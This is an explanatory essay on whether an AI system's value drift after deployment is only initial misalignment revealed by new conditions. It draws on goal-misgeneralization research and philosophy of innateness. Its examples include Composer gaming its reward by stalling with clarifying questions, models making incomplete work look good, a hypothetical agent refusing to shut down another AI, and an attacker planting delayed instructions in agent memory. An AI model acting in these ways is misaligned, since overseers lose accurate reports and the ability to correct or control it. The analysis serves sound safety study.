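# Is value drift after deployment only initial misalignment revealed by new conditions?

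## What does it mean for an AI system's values to drift after deployment?

Value drift is a lasting change, after an AI system's release, in what the system's behaviour favours or aims at. Examples would include an assistant that grew steadily more willing to flatter its users, or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or a file store) that came to serve a different group from the one its developers had in mind. People who study such changes disagree about their nature, largely because they disagree about what training fixes in a system and what it leaves open. One view is that training has already fixed how the system would respond to any input, so the change is an old flaw revealed by new conditions. Another is that events during use can produce a fault that a description of the released model alone would not include.

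### What training fixes

Most of these systems are built around a large language model. A language model takes in text, splits it into short pieces called tokens, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. It produces a reply by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text, and running the computation again. The computation uses numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which together with the input determine the probability of every possible reply.

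Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no settled way of responding to users. In post-training, developers give it one by training it further on examples of good replies, or by rewarding replies that human raters or other models prefer. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, attributes a model's default behaviour, refusal tendencies and normative leanings to this second stage.

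Deployment is the release of a model for people to use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing means the developer stops changing the weights. Outside evaluators therefore test the same model that people will use, and users' conversations don't change it.

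A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained and tested on and those it receives later, and some shift is nearly unavoidable. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its model Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder. So the released model serves users whom the simulation reproduced badly or left out.

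### Values as dispositions

The claim that a model values honesty can be purely about its behaviour: the model tends to give true answers over a wide range of inputs, including ones where a lie would make the task easier. Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. A glass sitting on a shelf is brittle because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, a trained disposition is a tendency, fixed by training, to respond in a certain way to certain inputs, whether or not those inputs ever occur.

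The dispositional reading leaves open whether a model cares about honesty, or experiences anything at all. Much of the field's measurement leaves these questions open too. For example, *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which tests how stored facts about a user shift a model's reasoning, tracks the reasoning the model writes out and makes no claim about hidden cognition behind it. The dispositional reading does require a pattern, so one odd reply is weak evidence of a value, and a change that disappears with the next question is weak evidence of drift.

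Whether values have drifted also depends on whether one ascribes them to the model or to the whole system. The model is the set of weights and the computation that uses them. The system that a user deals with also includes software that gives the model the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and often notes from earlier conversations. A frozen model keeps the same dispositions throughout deployment, but the system can still come to behave differently because the software may give the model different text.

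Seth Herd, who writes on the alignment of agents built from language models, gives an example that challenges this distinction. Developers have trained an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people. While working, the agent reasons about what a person is, concludes that the word really covers some kinds of animals or AIs, and stores the conclusion. From then on it applies its old values very differently. If it orders food for a canteen, it might stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it manages a company's software, it might refuse to shut down another AI agent. The case is hypothetical, but people go through something similar. Herd mentions the child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian.

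### Where a change can lodge

Herd's agent could store its conclusion in any of three places, and the place determines how long the change lasts and who could undo it.

The nearest is the context, the text that the model can take into account at one moment: instructions, messages, documents, and the model's own earlier output. If the agent reaches its conclusion halfway through a session, the conclusion stays in the context and affects, sometimes strongly, everything the agent writes afterwards. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent agents mostly held to their assigned goal of maximizing profit under pressure to abandon it. But when their context already contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too. If nothing carries over when the session ends, the next one begins without the conclusion, and the change was too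 short-lived to count as value drift.

In the simplest kind of memory that outlasts a session, the agent writes a note to a file, and the software later puts the note into the context of a new session. The weights don't change. Several agents can share one store, so that a note written by one reaches the others. Persistent state is the general name for whatever carries over from one session to the next, including memory files, shared documents and updated weights. Herd's story depends on persistent state of some kind, because the agent has to keep treating hens or AIs as people next week.

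The third place is the weights, which continual learning updates from the system's experience while it is in use. Suppose the developer trained Herd's agent on records of its own sessions, including those in which it had acted on its new idea of a person. The wider meaning of "people" might then become part of how the model interprets any instruction, with no written note for an engineer to find. Tallam says that changing an agent's written self-description alters the instruction, while changing its weights alters the interpreter of the instruction. A change to the weights is also harder to reverse. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

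*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts a model's stored internal activations, the intermediate results of its computation, as another place where experience can persist. These are efficient because they don't need to be translated back into words, but they are hard for a person to inspect or edit. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses "continual learning" for agents that revise written notes about their own skills while the model stays frozen. Restricting the term to changes in a model's weights is more useful for questions about drift because it distinguishes changes in the model from changes in the notes it reads.

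Tallam also offers a compact notation for the whole process. Let xₜ be the complete state of an agent at time t, with its weights, self-description and memories. Given a task uₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ with a probability that depends on uₜ and xₜ. Then the state itself may change:

xₜ₊₁ = M(xₜ, uₜ, eₜ, aₜ)

Here eₜ stands for events in the environment, and M for everything that can rewrite the state, such as the memory software or a training process. For a frozen model without memory, M changes nothing from one session to the next. In Herd's case, aₜ includes writing the note, and the note is part of xₜ₊₁, so the agent's output has become one of the causes of its later behaviour.

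### What deployed systems do at the end of 2026

Every deployed language model uses context. Memory was an extra feature until recently, but *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful memories, describes it as a standard component of agents in commercial use.

The large consumer assistants work this way. Claude saves memories as separate topics during a chat without being asked, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The feature is on by default for individual plans, and Claude can also use these memories when the user gives it a longer task in the cloud. Users can read, edit and delete the memories, but deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes a background process in ChatGPT that reads many past conversations and builds an up-to-date picture of the user,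 with a summary that the user can correct.

Anthropic provides developers who build their own agents with a memory tool that is close to Herd's set-up. The agent checks a directory before it starts a task, and it can create, read, update and delete files there to keep what it learns while working. The tool handles a note about where invoices go the same way as a note about who counts as a person. The developer's application carries out the file operations, so a developer could add a check that separates the two kinds of note.

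A model's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed after deployment. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still some way off. In late November, Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, still described models as normally trained and then frozen. Downes was discussing a research paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights, which they tested by giving it a broken version to repair.

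Composer is an exception among released products. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for regressions and releases it, as often as every five hours. Each version stays fixed while it serves users, so this is continual learning in rapid steps. These updates can still change the model in ways nobody intended. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because the reward scheme could not penalize code that the model had not written. The engineers noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. By the dispositional standard, this was a small change after release in what the model's behaviour favoured.

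### Changes that are easy to mistake for value drift

Most of what a system stores should change its behaviour but not its aims. OpenAI gives the example of a user who plans a July trip to Singapore. After the trip, OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to record it as a past event and the assistant to stop recommending restaurants there. The assistant still aims to suggest a suitable dinner. Beliefs can also become less accurate without changing the system's aims. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "memory drift" for stored knowledge that departs from the truth, and "goal drift" for behaviour that moves away from the original instructions because of biases accumulated in memory. Herd's agent is hard to classify this way because its note has the form of a belief about what a word covers, but that belief determines whose interests the agent serves.

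A loss of competence can look like a change in values. If Herd's agent began sending orders to the wrong supplier by mistake, people would get less help from it, though it would still be trying to help them. Some of the literature calls this "drift". *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, examines biased memories that lead agents to choose worse settings when they call a tool, and scores the result as degraded performance. An agent that has become less competent usually fails those it used to help without benefiting anyone else, whereas Herd's agent, with its new aims, would place its egg orders accurately, but with a farm that treats hens better.

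A change in instructions can also explain a change in behaviour. If the canteen's manager had told the agent to consider animal welfare, the same orders would show a stable disposition to follow the manager's instructions. Memory complicates this, because assistants now store instructions and preferences and apply them months later. Software that repeatedly summarizes its own notes can also turn a mild preference into a strong one, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* illustrates. The system can then act on a demand that the user never made, so the user's instructions no longer explain its behaviour.

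Finally, a developer may replace the model. A new release can behave quite differently from the old one, but a company chooses to make that change and can test the new version before anyone uses it. Conversations may feed into such releases. *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if a user has the relevant setting on. Releases are harder to distinguish from drift when they come every few hours, as Composer's can. Replacing the model also does not necessarily remove what the system has stored. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that experience gathered by agents with frozen weights remained useful when transferred to other models. If the developer of Herd's agent installed a new model but kept the old memory directory, the note about "people" would still be there for the new model to read.

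The behaviour of Herd's agent now favours beings that it used to disregard, and will do so for as long as the note remains. The agent has not become less capable, nobody has told it to care about hens or AIs, and its developer has not released a new model, so the change fits the definition of value drift. Yet its weights are the same, and it still follows the rule of being helpful, harmless and honest toward people. Perhaps training never settled who or what counts as "people", and the agent eventually met a case that its training examples had not covered. If so, this is close to what researchers call goal misgeneralization, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that fitted its training data but was not the intended one. Did the agent's values change when it stored the note, or did it apply the values it had from the start to a new case?

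## Why think that drift is only earlier misalignment coming to light?

One answer is that Herd's agent applied the values it already had, and the note only recorded the result. The latent-misalignment view extends this answer to value drift in general. On this view, a deployed system that starts to favour the wrong things was already misaligned at release, and new inputs exposed the fault.

In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

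1. Training fixes a model's weights, and the weights settle how likely the model is to give each possible reply to each possible input, including inputs that nobody has tried.
2. After release, events can affect the model's behaviour only by changing its inputs or, if it goes on learning, by supplying data to an update procedure that the developer chose beforehand.
3. So, chance aside, a lasting change in behaviour means that the system has met inputs unlike those its developers trained and tested it on.
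4. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal on such inputs has generalized wrongly from its training data.
5. Wrong generalization is a fault in what training produced, so the system had the fault at release.

For a frozen model, the claims about weights and inputs describe how the software works. They give the argument much of its appeal because they seem to leave no way for a new fault to arise. The claims about generalization are more disputable and rest largely on research from 2021 and 2022, much of it on agents that play simple games.

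### The system's state, step by step

Let θ stand for a model's weights and cₜ for its context at step t, which combines outside input, oₜ, with whatever the software loads from memory, mₜ. The output is

yₜ = f(θ, cₜ)

where f includes the random draw of tokens, rₜ. The memory software then produces the next memory from the old one, the context and the output:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, cₜ, yₜ)

The system starts at release with a memory m₀, which may be empty. Its first output depends on θ, m₀, o₀ and r₀. The software makes m₁ out of m₀, c₀ and y₀, so m₁ depends on the same four things. The second output adds o₁ and r₁ to the list, and so on. Repeated substitution gives

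mₜ = G(θ, m₀, o₀ … oₜ₋₁, r₀ … rₜ₋₁)

The agent's own outputs no longer appear on the right-hand side. In Herd's example, writing the note helped cause the later egg orders, but the weights, the starting memory, the inputs and the random draws had already determined that the agent would write it.

Continual learning adds one more equation:

θₜ₊₁ = L(θₜ, dataₜ)

The data are records of contexts and outputs, usually with ratings or rewards attached. The ratings count as outside inputs, and any random shuffling of the data as a draw. The weights and memory at any time are therefore still a function of θ₀, m₀, the outside inputs and the draws. Together, U and L play the same role as M in Tallam's equation. If engineers change the learning rule, as Cursor's did when they altered Composer's reward, their decision is also an outside input.

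Those outside inputs can make a large difference. Suppose a developer releases two copies of Herd's agent with identical weights and empty memories, one to run a canteen and one to manage a company's software. A month later they hold different notes and treat different beings as people. Every difference between them comes from chance or from what they encountered after release. A defender of the latent-misalignment view can correctly reply that the same weights produced both results. But that would also be true of two copies that stayed aligned forever, because the formula has no term for goals or for what anyone intended. Without a reason to count the later behaviour as a training error, the argument would be little more than determinism.

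### From new inputs to the wrong goal

Research on goal misgeneralization offers one reason to think so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats training as a search for weights that score well on the training data. Two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well there but behave differently on later inputs. Which set training produces then depends on inductive biases, meaning the sorts of solution that a model and its training algorithm tend to find, and on accidents such as the random initial weights.

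In their simplest example, an assistant learns to book flights for a woman called Alice by looking for three weights, on cost, stops and night flights, that reproduce her past choices. Alice's real weights are (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both training cases she picked the only non-stop flight, so the weights (1, −5, 2), which favour expensive night flights, reproduce her choices just as well. Suppose Alice then has two non-stop flights to choose from, one by day at a cost of 4 and one at night at a cost of 8. Her own weights give them scores of −4 and −11, but the learned weights give them 4 and 10, so the assistant books the night flight. The assistant's weights have not changed since training, and the two training cases did not reveal the problem.

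Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further adjustment. The model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would make it perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal instead. The definition does not require the model to represent the goal internally or desire to reach it, which suits a dispositional reading of values.

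Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization more narrowly. Their definition covers reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts an agent so that its actions earn more reward. An agent trained on a reward R misgeneralizes if it earns little of that reward in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward, R′. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare the probability of the agent's path τ averaged over agents that pursue various rewards, p_agt(τ), with its probability averaged over "devices", p_dev(τ). Devices map observations to actions without pursuing anything. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average greater than p_dev(τ). They checked this on artificial paths in a grid. The formula gave a probability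 of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

The requirement of competence excludes many failures. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was only a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went the wrong way, the agent skilfully followed it from penalty to penalty, although it could observe its own rewards. In this second case, it had misgeneralized its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that greater competence can make matters worse, because an agent with a biased idea of what is rewarding can use better predictions about the world to plan toward the wrong goal.

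Both definitions also depend on what the designers intended, which the training data may not reveal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). They call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same weights would have generalized correctly. Similarly, one can call Herd's agent misaligned at release only if its developers meant "people" to exclude hens and AIs, or would have said so if asked.

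### The agent that ignored the coin

In the best-known demonstration, now several years old, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they tested it with the coin in random places, it got through the levels as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end.

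In a further test, the experimenters made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. Training had also produced a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Even in this small agent, two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.

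More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found that if the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when training minimizes the worst-case regret, the furthest an agent can fall short of the best achievable result. This is because a single situation in which the two goals conflict can determine the worst case, even if such situations are too rare to affect the average much. In grid-world tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find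 the ideal policy.

CoinRun is close to an ideal case for the latent-misalignment view. The agent had no memory and its weights did not change, so its actions depended only on its weights and the current screen. Moving the coin exposed a disposition the agent had learned in training. The move had no lasting effect on the agent, which would have collected the coin as before if the experimenters had put it back at the right-hand end. The behaviour of a system like this changes lastingly only if the new conditions persist.

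Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants for Alice when it should have learned to book whatever she prefers. Once the pandemic starts, she would rather meet friends by video. The assistant keeps urging her to go to restaurants, and even falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus. Many features of the world stay constant throughout a model's training, and any of them may change after its release.

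### When the agent changes its own conditions

An agent can also create the new conditions itself. In another game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent collects apples for reward while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200. After the first 25 steps the agent had often destroyed every monster, yet it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced a grid without monsters and did not make this mistake. Nobody altered the rules or the weights between the 25th step and the 200th, and the conditions changed because the agent had destroyed the monsters.

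Tree Gridworld, from the same 2022 paper, goes further by removing the distinction between training and deployment. The agent learns the whole time, and the environment never resets. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops on a grid that holds up to ten. The chance that a new tree appears rises with the number standing, from one in a million with none to about 9% with one and about 29% with nine.

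Shah and colleagues ran 256 copies of the grid at once. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything. As it learned to chop, its reward rose, until most of the grids had no trees left. A long period of almost no reward followed. Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when few remained, and to chop eagerly only when seven or more were standing. In versions where nothing could grow back on a bare grid, the agent never recovered.

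Shah and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralization by treating everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as its training data. Before the collapse, the agent had always done better by chopping faster, so its experience fitted a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. The agent had learned a goal too close to the latter. The scarcity it then caused was the distribution shift.

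Describing the case this way extends the argument to continual learning but weakens the claim that the fault was initial. If training data include everything so far, the "initial" moment moves later with every step. Shortly before it cleared the grids, the agent was disposed to chop too much, but when it first started, it barely chopped at all. It started with a learning rule that would lead it to overchop in that environment and later, as long as trees could regrow, to stop overchopping.

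### Evidence from language models

These game-playing agents were small networks, and researchers designed most of the environments to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence about how likely the failure is in practice. There is also evidence from language models, which are larger, but it is harder to interpret.

Shah and colleagues also tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten examples of simple algebra, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks for the missing values and then gives the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering. The ten examples served as the training data, so Gopher picked up the wrong goal from the prompt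 after its actual training had ended, but its tendency to pick up goals from prompts came from that training.

Shah and colleagues could not establish the cause in another case, in which InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They suggest that its training included few harmful questions, so the data was consistent with the goal of always giving an informative answer. But OpenAI had told the people who rated replies during training to put helpfulness above harmlessness. If the raters preferred answers like this one, the model learned what its training rewarded, and the fault was in the reward, a problem researchers call goal misspecification. A system can have both problems at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. In either case, the fault would have arisen before release.

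The same ambiguity affects recent models. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from 2026, describes models that often seem to make sloppy or incomplete work look good, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard for a program to check. Good feedback is scarce for such tasks. A misgeneralized goal might well show up on them, but so might the effects of a reward that favoured good appearances from the start.

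Some dispositions appear only with very specific inputs. In a podcast summary, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes research by Owain Evans on Anthropic's model Claude. When Evans asked how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A test without any mention of investing would have missed this. The finding supports the claim that training can leave unnoticed tendencies in a model, though a tendency that was there throughout is not drift.

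In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues study gradual change in agents that operate for long periods without supervision. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) reports that they found agents' goals drift at inference time, while the model is producing outputs. A model's weights are normally fixed at that stage, so the explanation has to lie in the growing context and in how the model was disposed to respond to it. This fits the formal picture, but it doesn't show that the agents had the later goal when they started.

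### Two commenters who come close

Versions of this argument, some of them partial, appear in online discussions of drift. Clymer and colleagues examine the hypothesis that repeated modifications will generally misalign a system that starts out aligned. One reader objects in a comment to using the word "drift" when reinforcement learning on task completion leads a system to behave badly in a coherent way. To the reader, this sounds like training on "a non-alignment goal" and, unsurprisingly, getting an AI that isn't aligned.

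The objection attributes the fault to training, which may include training after release. If a developer keeps training a deployed model on the wrong objective, an earlier version may not have had the fault. The commenter also accepts that changes can undo the effects of fine-tuning. A current model would then tend to revert to its behaviour from pretraining, and would probably act incoherently rather than pursue a new goal. But the commenter thinks it a mistake to assume that powerful AI will start out aligned and only need protection from later training.

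The other remark is from a comment on *Value drift threat models*, a forum post about advanced AI. The commenter, apparently the post's author, argues in reply to Seth Herd that some of what Herd had classed as goal change is closer to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it. As an agent becomes smarter and thinks more about what it wants, outsiders may see it caring less and less about the intended goal. But from the agent's point of view, "no goal changes are happening", and it is only getting better at what it was doing before.

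That remark covers only some cases, and the post treats drift as a real danger. It draws on shard theory, in which an agent's values consist of many "shards", computations that steer behaviour and become active in particular contexts, as LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page explains. The post describes a hypothetical AI with a thousand shards, one of which is care for humans. The AI builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. Power-seeking survives each step because it is useful in almost any environment. Care for humans probably doesn't, because each successor has a different concept of it and nothing outside the later, more powerful systems can reliably correct them. The first AI had the right value, so the later misalignment was not a goal it had been hiding. A defender of the latent-misalignment view could still say that the original fault was the first AI's disposition to build successors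 without preserving that value.

According to another comment on the post, drift has the same kind of cause as CoinRun's failure but is a risk even for aligned systems. The commenter says value drift involves extending values to strange situations in ways that don't depend on what one's current values would endorse. A rapid and permanent change of environment is enough to cause it, and humans run the same risk. On this account, a system could be aligned in familiar situations and drift in unfamiliar ones, whereas on the latent-misalignment view, a system that would go wrong in unfamiliar situations was never fully aligned.

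## Is the claim anything more than determinism?

Few people could meet that standard. Suppose a woman cared little about animals until she visited a slaughterhouse at forty and became a lifelong vegetarian. Her earlier character and her later experiences together produced the change. If that shows she had a vegetarian's values all along, then nobody has ever changed their values, and people only discover the ones they already had.

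The same reasoning gives contradictory results when applied to AI systems. Almost any model would stay helpful under some sequences of inputs and turn harmful under others, so by this reasoning it would be both latently aligned and latently misaligned.

The reasoning also doesn't explain why we should trace misalignment back to release and no further. Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers. Those starting weights, the training data, the training procedure and chance together determine the weights at release, so by the same logic the untrained network was already misaligned. Nobody believes this, because the random numbers held no trace of the later goal and training supplied it. If training can supply a goal that the starting weights lacked, events after release may be able to do the same. A defender of the latent-misalignment view may answer that release is when the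 developer has to decide whether the system is safe. That is a good reason to look for faults at release, but it doesn't show that any particular fault was there.

### An older dispute with the same shape

Philosophers have long had a similar argument about whether people are born with knowledge. In the seventeenth century, defenders of innate knowledge held that certain truths are in the mind from birth, such as that nothing can both be and not be. John Locke objected, in the first book of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, that small children show no sign of knowing this. He added that if the defenders meant only that children are capable of learning it, then every truth anyone learns would be innate, since people must have been capable of learning it.

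A critic named Lowde answered that innate notions are conditional and appear only with help from the senses and some earlier cultivation. Locke replied that this was his own view in different words, because until the mind has that help, it has only a capacity for these notions.

In *The Idea of Innateness*, first published in 1975, Stich (2011) turns Locke's complaint into a test. If an account of innateness makes all knowledge innate, a "humdrum" thesis has probably replaced an exciting one. Stich then looks for an account that passes, starting from Descartes's remark that ideas are innate in the way gout is innate in some families. Babies in these families don't have gout, but they are born with a disposition to develop it.

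Stich says a person has a disease innately if, from the start of life, it has been true that he would show the symptoms at the relevant age *in the normal course of events*. The condition must hold from the start of life to exclude a child who caught a slow infection in infancy and would also show symptoms at a certain age. The qualification about the normal course of events allows for a child whose disease is cured before any symptoms appear. Someone who would fall ill only in special circumstances, such as exposure to a toxin, is merely susceptible.

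Both distinctions are useful for AI systems. Suppose an attacker writes an instruction into an agent's memory file that takes effect a month later. The agent is disposed to misbehave from the day the instruction is written, but it wasn't at release, so it resembles the infected child. A model that would adopt a bad goal only after reading certain unusual documents is more like the person susceptible to a toxin.

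### Three readings of the claim

"The misalignment was there from the start" can therefore mean several things, and they differ in how much they rule out.

On the determination reading, the system's starting state and later inputs together determine what happens, apart from chance. This follows from how the software works. It would be false only if something other than the system's weights, stored state, inputs and random draws could affect its behaviour. An engineer who seemed to find such a thing would probably conclude that the list of inputs was incomplete. The determination reading therefore gives no basis for predicting whether a model will drift. By contrast, the hypothesis about repeated modification that Clymer and colleagues examine could easily be false, and they think it probably is for current agents built on language models.

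The latent-goal reading makes the much stronger claim that the system already had the later goal at release and lacked only the occasion to act on it. Stich illustrates a similar idea about belief with a tape recorder, where throwing the switch starts the message but supplies none of its words. Khalidi, in *Innate Cognitive Capacities*, uses this idea to define an innate capacity as one that tends to appear in response to input much poorer than the capacity itself. The agent that ignored the coin fits this definition well, because moving the coin gave it no information about running to the right.

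If a model has a latent goal, short prompts with little in common should bring out the same detailed goal, and copies of the model in very different deployments should end up with that goal. The latent-goal reading is false for a model if its copies acquire different goals depending on their inputs, or if its input spells out the new goal. Khalidi makes the same point about children, asking why prompting that is too explicit shouldn't be called teaching.

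Some drift does seem to reveal goals the model already had. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents whose instructions conflicted with strongly held values such as security and privacy. The agents were much more likely to break instructions that opposed those values than to drift away from those values. A latent-goal account predicts this asymmetry, because the agents were moving toward preferences they had before the task began. But adversarial pressure and accumulated context were also likely factors in these experiments, so the preferences alone may not have been enough to cause the drift.

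The susceptibility reading lies between these two. On this reading, the system lacked the later goal at release but was disposed to acquire it when given certain inputs. If so, the goal's content should depend on what the inputs contain, and copies that never receive those inputs should not develop it. Some models should also acquire it more easily than others. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* describes a risk of this kind, in which a misaligned model leaves contaminated material that influences other models that are aligned but "susceptible".

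A susceptibility claim has to specify which inputs would lead the model to acquire the goal. The claim is then false if the model receives those inputs and doesn't acquire the goal. If the inputs aren't specified, the claim means only that a model which acquired a goal was able to acquire it, and Locke's objection applies in full.

No sharp line separates a latent goal from a susceptibility. Stich points out that nobody has a good measure of how much information an experience contains, and that nearly every belief about the world goes beyond the evidence for it. Someone who has watched a few armadillos eat both plants and meat may conclude that all armadillos do, and the step from "a few" to "all" comes from the mind. A language model that reads three examples and extends the pattern to a fourth has also added something of its own. One might then ask how much of a drifted goal came from the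 model and how much from the deployment.

### The model or the deployment?

Geneticists have faced the same question about genes and environments. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of a 1974 paper) explains why it often has no answer. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man does all the bricklaying while his partner prepares the mortar, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick tells us nothing about who contributed more.

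Lewontin recommends instead studying the norm of reaction, a table or graph that gives an organism's observable trait for each combination of genes and environment. He plots one for fruit flies, using older measurements of how well larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines cross, so a chromosome that gives larvae a survival advantage at one temperature could put them at a disadvantage at another.

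A model has a norm of reaction too. The invented figures below give the percentage of tasks on which each of two models pursues the wrong aim in two kinds of deployment.

| | Starts fresh each session | Keeps notes between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 21% |
| Model B | 1% | 1% |

When both models keep notes, model A goes wrong on 21% of tasks and model B goes wrong on 1%. A company that runs both models with notes would be right to blame the model for that difference, while a company that runs only model A, sometimes with notes and sometimes without, would be right to blame the notes, which are part of the deployment.

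Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, show how to state such comparisons exactly. They define a cause's contribution as the difference it makes relative to a chosen alternative, with everything else held constant. If T is the rate of misbehaviour, M the model, D the deployment, and an asterisk marks the alternative, the model's contribution is

T(M, D) − T(M*, D)

With notes, choosing model A over model B contributes 21 − 1 = 20 percentage points. With model A, keeping notes also contributes 21 − 1 = 20. The two contributions add up to 40 points, although the rate rises by only 20 between the safest combination and the worst. Northcott and Piccinini accept that contributions need not add up to the whole. Each contribution is still useful because it predicts the effect of one change. Here, either switching to model B or removing the notes would be enough to bring the rate back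 to 1%.

One might try to recover proper shares by working with averages, as geneticists often do. The method that Lewontin criticizes splits an individual's deviation from the average into parts:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is the individual's result, and μ is the overall average. G is the average for everyone with the same genes, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE is the part due to the particular combination of genes and environment, and e is whatever remains. In the table, models replace genes and deployments replace environments.

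If all four combinations are equally common, the overall average is 6%, while model A and the deployment with notes each average 11%. Model A with notes is 15 points above the overall average. The formula assigns 5 of those points to the model, 5 to the notes and 5 to the combination.

Suppose that both models are equally common but nine-tenths of their work is done with notes. The overall average rises to 10%, and model A with notes is 11 points above it. The formula assigns 9 of those points to the model, 1 to the notes and 1 to the combination. If instead model A does nine-tenths of the work, and each model's work is split equally between the two deployments, the formula assigns 1 point to the model and 9 to the notes. The figures in the table are the same in both cases. As Lewontin says of genes and environments, such an analysis describes the current mix and reveals little about the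 causes.

The shares can be separated in one special case, when each factor adds the same amount regardless of the other. For example, if model A went wrong on 3% of tasks without notes and 5% with them, and model B on 1% and 3%, then using model A instead of B would always add 2 percentage points, and so would using notes. Lewontin thinks people assume this far more often than they have evidence for it. The little evidence there is on language models doesn't support the assumption either. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned two models and tested them with scenarios in which obeying the law conflicted with self-preservation. One, a version of Llama, hardly drifted, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. The researchers don't know why, and they call their results inconclusive.

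A table of this sort also doesn't show which feature of the notes matters. It could be their length, their age, or one sentence in one file. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for obscuring how hard it is to identify the measurable factors behind differences in a trait.

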